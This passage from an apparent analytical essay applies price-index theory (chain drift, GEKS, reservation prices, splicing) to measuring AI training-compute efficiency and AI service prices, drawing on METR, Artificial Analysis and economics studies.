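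To correct this, Oulton proposes replacing the observed weights with compensated weights. These are the weights a buyer would have chosen at each date's prices if its standard of living had stayed at its level in one chosen year. Changes in living standards no longer affect the weights, so the resulting index doesn't depend on the route.

Estimating these weights with a full model of demand for the roughly 650 items in Britain's Retail Prices Index would require at least 328 years of annual data. Oulton avoided this because the correction requires only the effect of income on each weight, not the effect of every price on every product. He summarised the relative prices of 70 products from 1974 to 2004 with six statistical components, which captured 97.8% of their variation. He then estimated how each product's share of spending varied with real income, holding those components constant, and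 removed the income effect.

The correction again requires choosing a base year. Oulton calculated 31 versions, one for each year's standard of living, and average inflation ranged from 5.91% a year with 2004 as the base to 6.39% with 1978. The ordinary chained Törnqvist index gave 6.15%, near the middle.

In the three-skill example the range could be much wider. Suppose the developer changed its weights only because better methods had left it better off, and not in response to relative requirements. At year 0's level of value, it would have kept the 80/15/5 split throughout, and the corrected gain would be 12.8. At year 2's level, it would have kept the 20/40/40 split, and the gain would be 45.7. Neither figure depends on the order of events. But the income effect can't be estimated from three dates, and AI developers have published nothing like Oulton's 31 years of data.

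### A contaminated test

So far every requirement has fallen. Chaining can do far more damage when a measured requirement falls and then rises again.

Suppose the true compute requirements of two skills, A and B, don't change. By date 1, B's test questions have leaked into the training data, so B appears to need ten times less compute. At date 2, evaluators notice the leak and withdraw the test, and the estimate returns to its old level. B's measured multiplier is 10 in the first link and 0.1 in the second, while A's is 1 in both. The developer believes the false result for a while, so B's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then falls to 0.4.

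| Formula | First link | Second link | Chained gain | Direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Paasche | 8.2 | 0.64 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Törnqvist | 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 1 |

The algorithms have not changed, but the chained Laspeyres index implies that training has become 4.5 times as expensive, and the chained Paasche index implies that it has become 5.2 times cheaper. The Laspeyres formula applies B's starting weight of 0.5 to the false improvement and the inflated weight of 0.8 to its reversal. The Paasche formula applies 0.8 to the improvement and 0.4 to the reversal.

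The Törnqvist error is much smaller. B's average weight is 0.65 in the first link and 0.6 in the second, so the result is $10^{0.65} \times 10^{-0.6} = 10^{0.05}$. In general, if a skill appears to improve by a factor $M$ and then returns to its starting level, the middle weight cancels out and the chained Törnqvist gain is $M^{(s^0 - s^2)/2}$, where $s^0$ and $s^2$ are the skill's weights at the start and end. If B's weight had returned to 0.5, there would be no error.

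The error remains even if the weight later recovers. Suppose B's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5 at date 3 while both requirements stay the same. Every multiplier in that link is 1, so the link is 1 regardless of the weights, and the index stays at 1.12. Ten such episodes would compound to a 3.2-fold gain in the index without any progress.

Price statisticians see the same pattern in supermarket sales. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, gives an example with two products and four periods. One product goes on sale at half price in period 2 and returns to full price in period 3. Purchases of it jump from 10 units to 5,000, drop to 1 while shoppers use up their stocks, and recover to 10 in period 4. The other product's price and quantity stay constant. In period 4 all prices and quantities are back at their period 1 levels, but the chained price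 index is 1.872 with the Laspeyres formula, 0.512 with Paasche and 0.972 with Törnqvist. Real sales can jump this much, since sales of a Dutch detergent rose about a thousandfold when its price halved.

The drift can also go the other way. Von Auer (2024) argues in *Inflation Measurement in the Presence of Stockpiling and Smoothing of Consumption* that stockpiling pushes a chained price index down and consumption smoothing pushes it up. In the contamination example, a final weight of 0.6 for B would have given a gain of 0.89, which looks like a loss of efficiency.

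Unlike a supermarket price, which rises again after a sale, the compute required under the best known methods should not rise, because developers can still use last year's method. Unless developers have lost access to some of their data, a rise in the measured requirement is a sign of measurement error. The remedy is to correct the earlier estimate and recalculate both links. Simply capping the requirement at its earlier level would keep the faulty estimate permanently and increase the false gain from 1.12 to 4.5.

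### How large drift is in real data

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a version of its consumer price index that chains the Törnqvist formula every month. Cage, Williams and Church (2021), in *“Chain drift” in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, checked it for drift using prices and spending weights for 211 kinds of goods and services in 38 areas, from December 1999 to December 2017. They estimated that chaining added 0.11% a year to measured inflation, or 2.1% over the whole period. A monthly chained Laspeyres index drifted upwards by about 1% a year on average.

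For 74% of the 70 individual product groups, the chained Törnqvist price index was within 5% of the direct one. But for fresh fruit, the chained index fell by 24% over the 18 years while the direct index rose by 37%. For video and audio products, the chained index fell by 19% and the direct one by 51%.

The estimate of drift also depended on the starting month. The chained index drifted from the direct index by nearly 5% with a December 1999 base, but by only 0.2% with a January 2000 base. Much of the apparent drift in the overall index therefore came from an unusual base month, so the direct index isn't necessarily more accurate than the chained one.

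Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, found much larger drift among individual products. They used records of some 300 million transactions in 178 categories of groceries and household goods, which about 30,000 British households a year scanned between 2012 and 2019. They calculated fixed-base, chained and multilateral indices from these records. A multilateral index uses comparisons among all the dates in a period. The monthly chained Törnqvist index fell by 16% over the eight years, while the multilateral version rose by 2.5% and the fixed-base Törnqvist index ended close to the multilateral one. In ten categories, the chained index fell by more than half, which the researchers reasonably consider implausible.

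The results probably differ from those of the American study mainly because of the level of detail. Cage and colleagues chained indices for broad categories, where discounts on single products partly average out, while Fox and colleagues chained data on individual barcoded products. For the same reason, an AI index that chains three broad skills should be safer than one that chains dozens of separate benchmarks, although AI's enormous multipliers increase the risk.

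A chained index can drift even without reversals. *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?* (Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler, 2024) examines American sales of electronics from 2011 to 2020. The price of a television or laptop model mostly falls over its life, while its share of spending rises and then declines. The chained Törnqvist index for televisions fell by 26.9% a year, compared with 17.5% for the paper's preferred multilateral index. Over almost ten years, those rates amount to a 22-fold and a 7-fold fall in price. For laptops the rates were 15.7% and 7.6%.

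Benchmarks may well go through a similar cycle, gaining weight while they are new and losing it once models have nearly solved them. The comparison is only suggestive, because Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler restrict their conclusion to goods with this pattern of prices and shares, and say it may not apply even to other information technology, such as services. The direction of drift is not reliable either. In the study by Cage and colleagues, the chained index for computers and related services fell slightly less than the direct one.

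### Chain trends, don't chain bounces

The usual rule goes back to the statisticians Bohdan Szulc and Peter Hill. In Diewert's summary, chaining is appropriate when prices and quantities trend smoothly, but not when they oscillate, or "bounce" in Szulc's term. Each link compares neighbouring dates, which is easy when costs trend because those dates resemble each other more than distant ones do. When costs bounce, a date may resemble one several periods earlier more than it resembles its neighbour.

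AI requirements trend strongly downwards, which favours chaining. But chaining also works better when the weights trend steadily, and quarterly weights can fluctuate just because a developer alternates between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Requirements can also fluctuate relative to each other, even if none ever rises, when research improves text one year and agentic work the next.

The German statistician Peter von der Lippe rejected chaining more generally. He defended what German economists called pure price comparison, the principle that an index should reflect only price changes. *Neuere Entwicklungen in der Preisstatistik und Indextheorie* (von der Lippe, 2010) argues that chained indices violate this principle. In an earlier article, *A Critique of International Recommendations Concerning Price Index Formulas* (von der Lippe, 1999), he complained that official bodies had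 abandoned the principle for formulas that are hard to interpret.

The three-skill example shows what he meant. The direct Laspeyres gain of 9.8 describes a single basket, the models of year 0. The chained Laspeyres gain of 14.3 is the gain for one basket multiplied by the gain for another, and no set of models exists whose total compute fell 14.3-fold.

Von der Lippe also drew on Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who objected in 1923 that prices and quantities from intermediate periods are a "foreign element" in a comparison of two dates. If a developer wants to know how much less compute it needs today than two years ago, last year's split does seem irrelevant.

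One answer is that a direct index also makes an assumption about the time between the two dates. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, observes that every formula for comparing two dates is equivalent to a Divisia-type index along some particular curve. For instance, the direct Törnqvist formula is exact when weights and logarithms of requirements move in straight lines. If the actual path is known and looks quite different, ignoring it seems hard to justify. This answers Bortkiewicz better than it answers von der Lippe's complaint about interpretation, which remains serious for any index that has to be explained to a court or a regulator.

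### Comparing every date with every other

Multilateral indices try to use the intermediate dates without depending so heavily on their order. The best-known method is GEKS, named after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. Statisticians first used it to compare prices between countries, which have no natural order to chain along. For dates 0 to $T$, the gain between date 0 and date $t$ is a geometric mean over every possible stopover:

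$$G_{\text{GEKS}}^{0,t} = \prod_{\tau=0}^{T} \left[G^{0,\tau}\,G^{\tau,t}\right]^{1/(T+1)}.$$

Each $G$ on the right is an ordinary two-date comparison, for which Fox and colleagues recommend the Törnqvist formula. In the three-skill example, the possible stopovers in going from year 0 to year 2 are years 0, 1 and 2. Stopping at year 0 or year 2 is the same as going directly, so each gives 24.2. Stopping at year 1 gives 34.4. The geometric mean of the three results is 27.2.

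The same method gives 4.2 for the first year and 6.5 for the second, and their product is again 27.2, because chained and direct comparisons always agree within a GEKS index. The order of events still has some effect, as swapping the two years of research lowers the gain to 21.9. The gains from the two orders differ by a factor of only 1.24, compared with 1.9 for the chained Törnqvist index.

In the contamination example, GEKS reduces the false gain from 1.12 to 1.04. Some error remains at date 2 because B's weight is still below its starting value. If date 3 repeats the requirements and weights of date 0, GEKS gives a gain of exactly 1 between the two dates, while the chained index is still at 1.12.

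A drawback is that new data change old results. The GEKS gain for the first year was 4.7 when only years 0 and 1 were available, and adding year 2 lowered it to 4.2. Statistical agencies avoid such revisions by calculating the index over a moving window of recent months and joining each new window to the published series. This reintroduces a little drift. With 25-month windows and an average over all possible joining months, Fox and colleagues found a typical drift of about 1.3 percentage points over eight years. Researchers who track AI progress could accept revisions, but a legal compute threshold that changed retroactively would cause problems.

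Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler object more fundamentally that every indirect route in the GEKS average is itself a small chain, so if chaining mixes changes in quality with changes in price, GEKS will also mix them to some extent. They prefer a weighted regression that explains the logarithm of each price by one effect for the product and another for the date. For the three skills, with requirements treated as prices, this regression gives a gain of 31.5. It has also been criticized, partly because it implies restrictive assumptions about buyers' preferences. Multilateral methods therefore still leave a choice, but here it is between 27.2 and 31.5 rather than between 24.2 and 34.4.

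### Checks to run

Anyone who publishes a chained efficiency index can test it for drift with the data they already have. The circularity test compares the product of the links with the direct comparison. The related unity test adds an artificial last date that repeats the first date's requirements and weights, then checks whether the chained gain returns to 1. The two tests give the same result for the Törnqvist formula. The three-skill example fails, with a final value of 34.4/24.2, or 1.42. This is a drift of 42% in two years, compared with the 2.1% that Cage and colleagues found in 18 years of consumer prices.

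Passing the test is weak evidence that an index is sound. A geometric mean with constant weights always passes because it ignores how much compute each skill uses. With equal weights, it gives 34.2 for the three skills regardless of the order in which the research happens.

If the index fails the check, the cause matters, because some of the gap between the chained and direct figures may be an improvement. The economist Gregory Kurtzon, whose work Cage and colleagues discuss, calls drift "good" if it comes from buyers' substitution and "bad" if it comes from the formula's failure to return to its starting point. The breakdown by skill can help distinguish the two. If most of the gap comes from a skill whose weight rose steadily as its requirement fell, the chained figure may well be better. If it comes from a skill whose estimate jumped and came back, the direct figure is safer.

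It also helps to compare the ratio between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices before and after chaining. In the smooth two-skill example, the ratio fell from 12.5 to 2.1 with four links. In the contamination example, it rose from 1 to about 24, a clear warning not to chain. The result with the December 1999 base shows why it is worth repeating the direct comparison from several starting dates before attributing a gap to chaining.

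The last check is to recalculate the index with longer links. Cage and colleagues found less drift when they updated the weights less often, and Fox and colleagues found less with quarterly than with monthly data. If annual and quarterly links give similar gains for an AI index, the choice of link length hardly matters. If the gains differ, the quarterly figures may mostly reflect noise.

Noise is a particular problem because AI requirements are hard to measure. Suppose an analyst estimates text's requirement in year 1 at half its true value. The measured multipliers for text become 8 and 1 instead of 4 and 2. The direct gain is unaffected, but the chained Törnqvist gain rises from 34.4 to 42.3 because text has a much larger weight in the first link than in the second. The same mistake for reasoning would lower the chained gain to 31.5.

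Links therefore need to be long enough for real progress to exceed the measurement error. A skill that improves tenfold a year improves by only about 21% in a month, so an error of a factor of two would be much larger than the progress a monthly link measures. Annual links are probably the shortest that current estimates can support, and even those may be too short for skills that improve only two- or threefold a year.

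## Handling skills and tests that appear or disappear

Every index described so far needs a compute requirement for each skill at both dates being compared, but with AI one of the two is often missing. Nobody in 2019 could have trained a model to finish a five-hour programming task, so that skill has no 2019 requirement. Tests also disappear, usually because the best models answer nearly every question correctly and evaluators stop running them.

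New goods cause the same problem in price statistics. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites Hausman's 1999 finding that the US consumer price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

### From impossible to possible

Suppose the three-skill developer could not do agentic work in year 0 with any amount of compute. Its year-0 split becomes 84% text and 16% reasoning, and everything else in the example stays the same.

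A Laspeyres index with the year-0 basket can still be calculated, but it will never show any agentic progress because the basket contains no agentic work. A Paasche index uses the year-0 requirement for a basket that does contain agentic work, which is infinite, so the gain is infinite too. The Törnqvist and Fisher formulas use both dates' weights and also give an infinite gain. In practice, statisticians drop the new skill, rescale the other weights to sum to one, and calculate the index over the skills that have a requirement at both dates.

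A chained index can include agentic work from the second link onward. With the Törnqvist formula, the first link covers only text and reasoning and gives a gain of 5.2. The second covers all three skills and gives 7.3, so the chained gain, their product, is 38. This figure excludes the change from impossible to possible in agentic work, which happened during the first link.

Dropping a skill also amounts to assuming a gain for it. The chained gain would still be 38 if agentic work had been possible in year 0 and its requirement had then fallen 5.8-fold, close to the average for the other two skills. A 5.8-fold fall is probably too small for something nobody could do a year earlier.

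### Estimating the missing requirement

Economists sometimes fill in the missing year-0 price with a reservation price, the lowest price at which a buyer would buy none of the good. This is consistent with year-0 purchases of zero. The equivalent for AI is the lowest compute requirement at which the developer would have chosen to do without agentic work.

The most computation a developer would have used to obtain a skill can be far below what the old methods would have needed. If the old methods would have needed $10^{30}$ operations, but the developer would have given up at $10^{26}$, the skill's gain should be measured from $10^{26}$.

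The choice of formula determines how much the estimate matters:

| Reservation requirement, as a multiple of the year-1 requirement | Chained Törnqvist gain | Chained Paasche gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (skill left out of the first link) | 38 | 93 |
| 10 | 40 | 101 |
| 100 | 47 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 2,239 |

A tenfold error in the reservation requirement changes the Törnqvist gain by only 19%, because agentic work has an average weight of 7.5% in the first link. With the Paasche formula, a large enough guess at the requirement determines almost the whole result.

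If the developer has a constant elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, one can avoid guessing the requirement. Written with the later date's weights, the true gain is

$$G_K = \left[\sum_i s_i^t\, m_i^{\,1-\sigma}\right]^{1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

When $\sigma$ is above 1, a skill with an infinite multiplier adds zero to the sum. If the new skill has weight $s_N$, what remains is

$$G_K = G_{\text{matched}} \times (1-s_N)^{-1/(\sigma-1)},$$

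where $G_{\text{matched}}$ is the gain over the other skills with their weights rescaled. So an infinite fall in the requirement can be worth a finite amount. Agentic work has a weight of 15% in year 1, which raises the first link by 18% at an elasticity of 2, by 38% at 1.5 and by 125% at 1.2. At an elasticity of 1 or less the gain is infinite, because no amount of the other skills could make up for having none of this one.

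The correction needs only one weight and one elasticity, but nobody seems to have estimated that elasticity for AI skills. For now, I'd treat any reservation figure as a sensitivity check rather than part of a headline index. A publisher who leaves the new skill out should at least state how much of the later date's compute the comparison covers. In the example, the first link covers 85% of that compute.

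### Splicing a new test onto an old one

Often the test changes while the skill stays much the same. Suppose the compute required on an old maths test falls from 1,000 units in year 0 to 100 in year 1. A harder test replaces it, requiring 5,000 units in year 1 and 500 in year 2. The two tests measure different levels of mathematics, so the fall from 1,000 to 500 should not be read as a twofold gain.

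An overlap splice links the two tests at the year in which both have a requirement. The gain is 10 on the old test up to year 1 and 10 on the new test after that, so the spliced gain is 10 × 10 = 100. This assumes that progress on the new, harder test before year 1 would have matched progress on the old one, which can't be checked if nobody could pass the new test then. An overlap splice is a chain in which one item changes, and it misses the gain at entry for the same reason a chain does.

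A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. It is then no longer useful for ranking new models, but it may still be useful for measuring efficiency. The compute needed to score 60% can keep falling long after the best models reach 98%, although someone has to keep testing small models to measure it.

When measurements of a test stop, a statistician can carry the last measured requirement forward, drop the test, or splice in a harder one. Carrying the requirement forward assumes no further progress, which is cautious because developers can still use the old method. Dropping the test assumes that progress on it continued at about the average rate.

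Prices need a little more care here, because sellers can withdraw a cheap offer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the lowest price of an old model sometimes rose because cheap platforms had stopped supporting it, and they excluded these increases. That makes sense for a study of efficiency, although a customer who still depended on the old model had to pay more.

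### How two capability indices changed their tests

METR revised the tasks behind its time horizons in January 2026. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and changed 53 others. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools, so METR kept their old estimates and joined them, without rescaling, to the new estimates for later models. The horizon doubles every 196 days on this "stitched" trend, as it did on the old one.

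Several models have estimates from both suites, which is the overlap a splice needs:

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single conversion factor fits these models. Rescaling the three oldest models by the change for the first GPT-4 would lower their horizons by 35% and make long-run progress look faster, while using the change for GPT-5 would raise their horizons by 55% and make progress look slower. GPT-4 is the natural choice because it is nearest in time to the oldest models, but the changes for its two versions differ.

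The new tasks also shortened the recent doubling time, from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023. The two sets of models differ slightly, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty. With the responsiveness of 0.454 and the fourfold annual growth in compute used earlier for agentic work, the shorter doubling time raises the implied efficiency gain from about 7-fold to about 18-fold a year.

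Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of a test suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the old and new versions side by side, so others can do their own splicing.

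The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which MIRI used for its estimate of catch-up progress, changes much more often. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions in 2026. None of the nine tests in the November version appeared in the same form in the January version.

Some of the tests were removed because of saturation. In its June revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the best models well enough. The company promised to keep running it on new models, which preserves the data for a later splice. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) declared GPQA Diamond saturated and removed it too.

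The version history lists the tests that were added or removed but gives no factor for converting old scores into new ones. The top score was 50 when version 4.0 came out, compared with 73 in the previous version, according to The Decoder's article on the release. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that comparing scores across versions can mix changes in the tests with changes in the models.

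Anyone measuring efficiency with these scores should therefore use the same version for both ends of each link. For example, they could estimate one year's compute multiplier from only version 3 scores and the next year's from only version 4 scores, then multiply the two. The drop from 73 to 50 then has no effect on the result.

### Following a model or following a tier

Studies of AI service prices face the same index problem and provide the clearest published examples of how much new items can matter. Their results can't be used directly as training-compute multipliers, because the prices customers pay to run models depend on hardware costs and profit margins as well as algorithms.

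A matched-model index compares each model's price with the price of the same model a month earlier. Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens, and a rival then launches an equally capable model B at $1. If neither price changes afterward, a matched-model index never falls, whereas an index that tracks the cheapest model of that capability falls by 90% when B launches.

Zhu calculated both kinds of index for January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%. A hedonic index, which does count new models when they arrive, fell by 0.51, or about 40% (the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89 in logs). It comes from the regression

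$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et},$$

where $p_{et}$ is the price of listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, and $\delta_t$ tracks the price at constant capability. The average posted price actually rose by 0.07 a year. The models on sale became so much more capable, however, that the improvement was worth a fall of 0.58, and the difference is the 0.51.

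Most of the decline came in three months when new models entered. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 arrived, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano arrived. In each of the three months with the largest movements, models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in its consumer price index, so the index would miss most of a decline like this one.

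The statistical models that Ho and colleagues fitted to training compute work much like a hedonic index. They cover all AI models at once, so a new one affects the estimate as soon as it appears. This works well for new levels of an existing skill, but it can't help with an entirely new skill, which has no place on the old scale.

The estimated decline also depends on how the analyst built the scale. Zhu linked older and newer benchmarks through ten anchor tests that models from both eras had taken. Six of them showed a pattern consistent with test questions leaking into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but the hedonic decline shrank from 0.51 to 0.34 a year because the regression depends on the distances between models as well as their order. With two other treatments of measurement error, the decline shrank from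 0.75 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.38.

Stable rankings are weak evidence that a splice is sound. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading in August, it noted that rankings remained largely consistent while scores rose slightly. That is reassuring for a customer choosing a model, but the rise could matter a good deal to someone converting scores into compute.

Korinek and McKelvey tracked tiers of capability instead of individual models. They took the lowest price in each tier every month and chained a Fisher index across the tiers, adding each new tier in the month after its introduction. The index fell by 97% a year, or 35-fold. Models' answers to benchmark questions also grew about 2.2 times longer each year, and adjusting for that reduces the annual fall to 94%, or 16-fold.

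With tiers, a cheaper model that enters an existing tier lowers the index immediately. The index misses only the gain from opening a new tier.

In logs, a 35-fold fall is about 3.6 a year, compared with Zhu's 0.07 for matched models and 0.51 for the hedonic index. Part of this gap is due to the different periods covered. Korinek and McKelvey's results cover 2023 to 2025, while Zhu's cover January 2025 to July 2026, and Zhu's hedonic index did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

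Zhu also reports a measure that helps separate the two causes. Over the same months, the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell by 0.46 a year, and the lowest price among those above the 75th percentile fell by 0.84. The decline is therefore 7 to 12 times as fast when measured by the cheapest capable model instead of by each individual model. The remaining gap, from 0.84 to 3.6, must come from the earlier period and differences in data and method.

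The tier data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), whose other findings give reasons to doubt both approaches. None of the ten leading models on the marketplace OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, so much of the time a matched-model index tracks models that customers are abandoning. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results but had less than 30% of usage. Many customers evidently don't regard models in the same tier as equivalent, so using the lowest price in a tier probably overstates their gains.

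An index built on tiers still requires a choice of which tiers to include. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model at or above various scores on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, for example, fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and using only data from then on raises the median to 200-fold a year.

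These are prices per token, and Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they use so many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, including reasoning tokens, with data from April 2024 onward. They found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the models with the best combinations of price and performance. The rate of decline also varied by score level. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

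If recently reached levels generally get cheaper fastest, the date at which a level enters the index matters. A statistician who waits a year for reliable data on a new level could miss its steepest decline. However, some of that early decline may just reflect an unusually expensive first model, which is a reason not to rush. Korinek and McKelvey's one-month delay seems a sensible compromise for prices, but training compute takes much longer to estimate.

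Bontadini and colleagues avoid matching by dividing each new model's launch price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year from March 2023 to March 2026, compared with 24.5% without the adjustment. But the capability scale has no natural zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as 15% better. Subtracting 100 from every score would preserve the differences between models but make GPT-5 count as 67% better. Zhu's regression doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero leaves its monthly price changes the same.

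### Recalculating the growth of AI output

Korinek and McKelvey use their price index to estimate how fast US output of AI services grew, then combine that estimate with the growth of training. Their figures show how much the treatment of new items matters compared with the choice of index formula.

The reported growth in inference is the growth in spending, about 2.4-fold a year, divided by the fall in prices. The reported growth in training is close to the growth in physical compute, about 3.1-fold, multiplied by an algorithmic gain of a little under 3, so it measures effective compute, with one multiplier for all skills.

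| | Growth factor, 2024 | Growth factor, 2025 | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference output | 38.98 | 38.54 | 1,502 |
| Training output | 8.82 | 8.88 | 78 |

Combining the two rows requires a quantity index, like Gerschenkron's for machinery, and this swaps the averages used earlier for efficiency gains. A Laspeyres quantity index is the arithmetic mean of the growth factors with base-year spending shares, and a Paasche quantity index is the harmonic mean with current shares:

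$$Q_L = \sum_i s_i^0\,\frac{q_i^t}{q_i^0}, \qquad Q_P = \left[\sum_i s_i^t\,\frac{q_i^0}{q_i^t}\right]^{-1}.$$

Korinek and McKelvey assume that inference and training each take half of the compute, so both have a share of 50% throughout. The two-year totals below are a new calculation from their growth rates, not figures they published:

| Formula | Growth of output over two years |
|---|---|
| Fixed-base Laspeyres | 790 |
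| Chained Laspeyres | 567 |
| Törnqvist | 343 |
| Chained Paasche | 208 |
| Fixed-base Paasche | 149 |

Korinek and McKelvey's yearly growth totals, 2,290% and 2,271%, compound to a 567-fold increase, which is the chained Laspeyres figure. But they use a chained Fisher index for their broader measure of AI GDP. With two items and equal shares, the Fisher and Törnqvist formulas give the same result, whether or not they are chained. If Korinek and McKelvey had also used either formula for output, measured output would have grown by about 1,750% a year, below the "over 2000%" in their abstract.

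The even split is a guess, because data on how companies divide their compute are extremely limited. The Törnqvist total would be 461 if inference had 60% of spending in every year, and 255 if it had 40%.

The choice of item affects the total more than either the formula or the split. If the price of inference had fallen at Zhu's matched-model rate instead of 16-fold a year, with spending unchanged, the Törnqvist total would drop from 343 to about 23. With Zhu's hedonic rate, it would drop to about 36. The periods differ, so neither figure is a serious estimate of growth in 2024 and 2025. But switching to Zhu's rates changes the total by a factor of 10 to 15, while the full range from fixed-base Laspeyres to fixed-base Paasche is a factor of 5.3.

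## When the skills that matter change

A skill's weight can also fall because developers lose interest in it, even if the skill stays in the index with good data at every date. Chaining works well when weights shift in response to changing compute requirements, as the earlier sections mostly assumed, but much less well when they shift because developers' preferences have changed.

### Cheaper, or more wanted

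A developer may give a skill more weight because the skill has become cheaper relative to others, which is substitution. Or the developer may want the skill more than before at any given requirement, which is a change of priorities. (A larger budget can move weights too, since richer households spend a smaller share on food. Most of what follows applies to that case as well.)

Chaining makes sense for substitution. While priorities stay the same, each shift in the weights shows how easily the developer can switch between skills, and short links use that information. In the two-skill example with an elasticity of 2, four links brought the Törnqvist gain almost to the true one. A change of priorities doesn't show how easily the developer can switch, because a developer who starts to care more about agents still has the same training methods.

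The weights alone don't show which of these happened. But for an assumed elasticity $\sigma$, one can calculate what substitution would have done by itself. If priorities had stayed as they were in year 0, the weight of skill $i$ in year $t$ would be

$$\hat{s}_i^t = \frac{s_i^0\, m_i^{\sigma-1}}{\sum_j s_j^0\, m_j^{\sigma-1}},$$

and any difference from the actual weight comes from changed priorities. The three-skill developer had two-year multipliers of 8 for text, 100 for reasoning and 50 for agentic work, and its split of compute went from 80/15/5 to 20/40/40:

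| Elasticity | Year-2 split with unchanged priorities | Gain by year-0 priorities | Gain by year-2 priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93/5/2 | 10.8 | 54.7 |
| 1 | 80/15/5 | 12.8 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 27/63/10 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

At an elasticity of 2, substitution explains nearly all of the fall in text's weight, but not the rise in agentic work's weight to 40%. With unchanged priorities, that weight would have reached only 10%. At an elasticity of 1, the weights wouldn't have moved if priorities had stayed the same, so the whole shift comes from changed priorities. At 0.5, compute would have moved towards text, so priorities must have changed even more to produce the split we see.

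The last two columns hold priorities fixed and let only substitution operate. The middle row is the easiest to check, because at an elasticity of 1 the true gain is a geometric mean with constant weights:

$$8^{0.8} \times 100^{0.15} \times 50^{0.05} \approx 12.8, \qquad 8^{0.2} \times 100^{0.4} \times 50^{0.4} \approx 45.7.$$

Both figures are correct. A developer with this one's year-0 priorities throughout would have gained 12.8-fold, and one with its year-2 priorities throughout would have gained 45.7-fold.

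The chained Törnqvist gain of 34.4 doesn't match the gain under either set of priorities (12.8 and 45.7), and unlike them it depends on the order of the research. It is close to the 34.1 given by the developer's split midway through the second year, but only by coincidence. At an elasticity of 2, the chained gain is higher than the gain under either set of priorities, though this may be partly because the chain has only two links.

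### Why shorter links don't help

Suppose a developer puts 90% of its compute into skill A and 10% into skill B. In the first year, researchers cut the compute needed for A tenfold and make no progress on B. The developer then reverses the split overnight. In the second year, researchers cut the compute needed for B tenfold and make no progress on A.

Over the two years, both requirements have fallen tenfold, so the gain is 10 for any fixed weights and any of the usual averages. The chained gain is $10^{0.9} \times 10^{0.9}$, or about 63. If the developer had instead favoured each skill in the year when the other improved, the chained gain would be about 1.6.

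Daily links would give the same 63, since the weights don't change within either year. Each link correctly measures the gain by the priorities of its own day, and the error comes from multiplying gains that refer to different priorities. Using 24 monthly links instead of two annual ones wouldn't change the three-skill developer's 34.4 either, if its weights and the logarithms of its requirements moved steadily within each year.

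The direction of the error depends on whether progress and priorities move together. They probably do in AI, because developers assign researchers to the skills they most want, and this correlation pushes the chained figure up. The opposite can happen when a developer turns to a skill because it has stalled and is holding back everything else.

### Two ways to allow for changing tastes

Economists have studied this problem for household spending. In *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, Baqaee and Burstein (2023) hold preferences fixed at one date, usually the last. They weight each past price change by the spending share that a buyer with those preferences would have chosen at the time, whereas a chained index uses the shares that buyers actually chose. The correction needs only the final shares and the elasticities of substitution, so a statistician doesn't have to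 know how tastes changed. The table's column for year-2 priorities uses this method.

Their main long-run application is Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for spending to move towards services such as health care, where productivity grows slowly. This shift slows overall growth. They found that the disease matters about twice as much for welfare if income or tastes, rather than relative prices, caused the shift.

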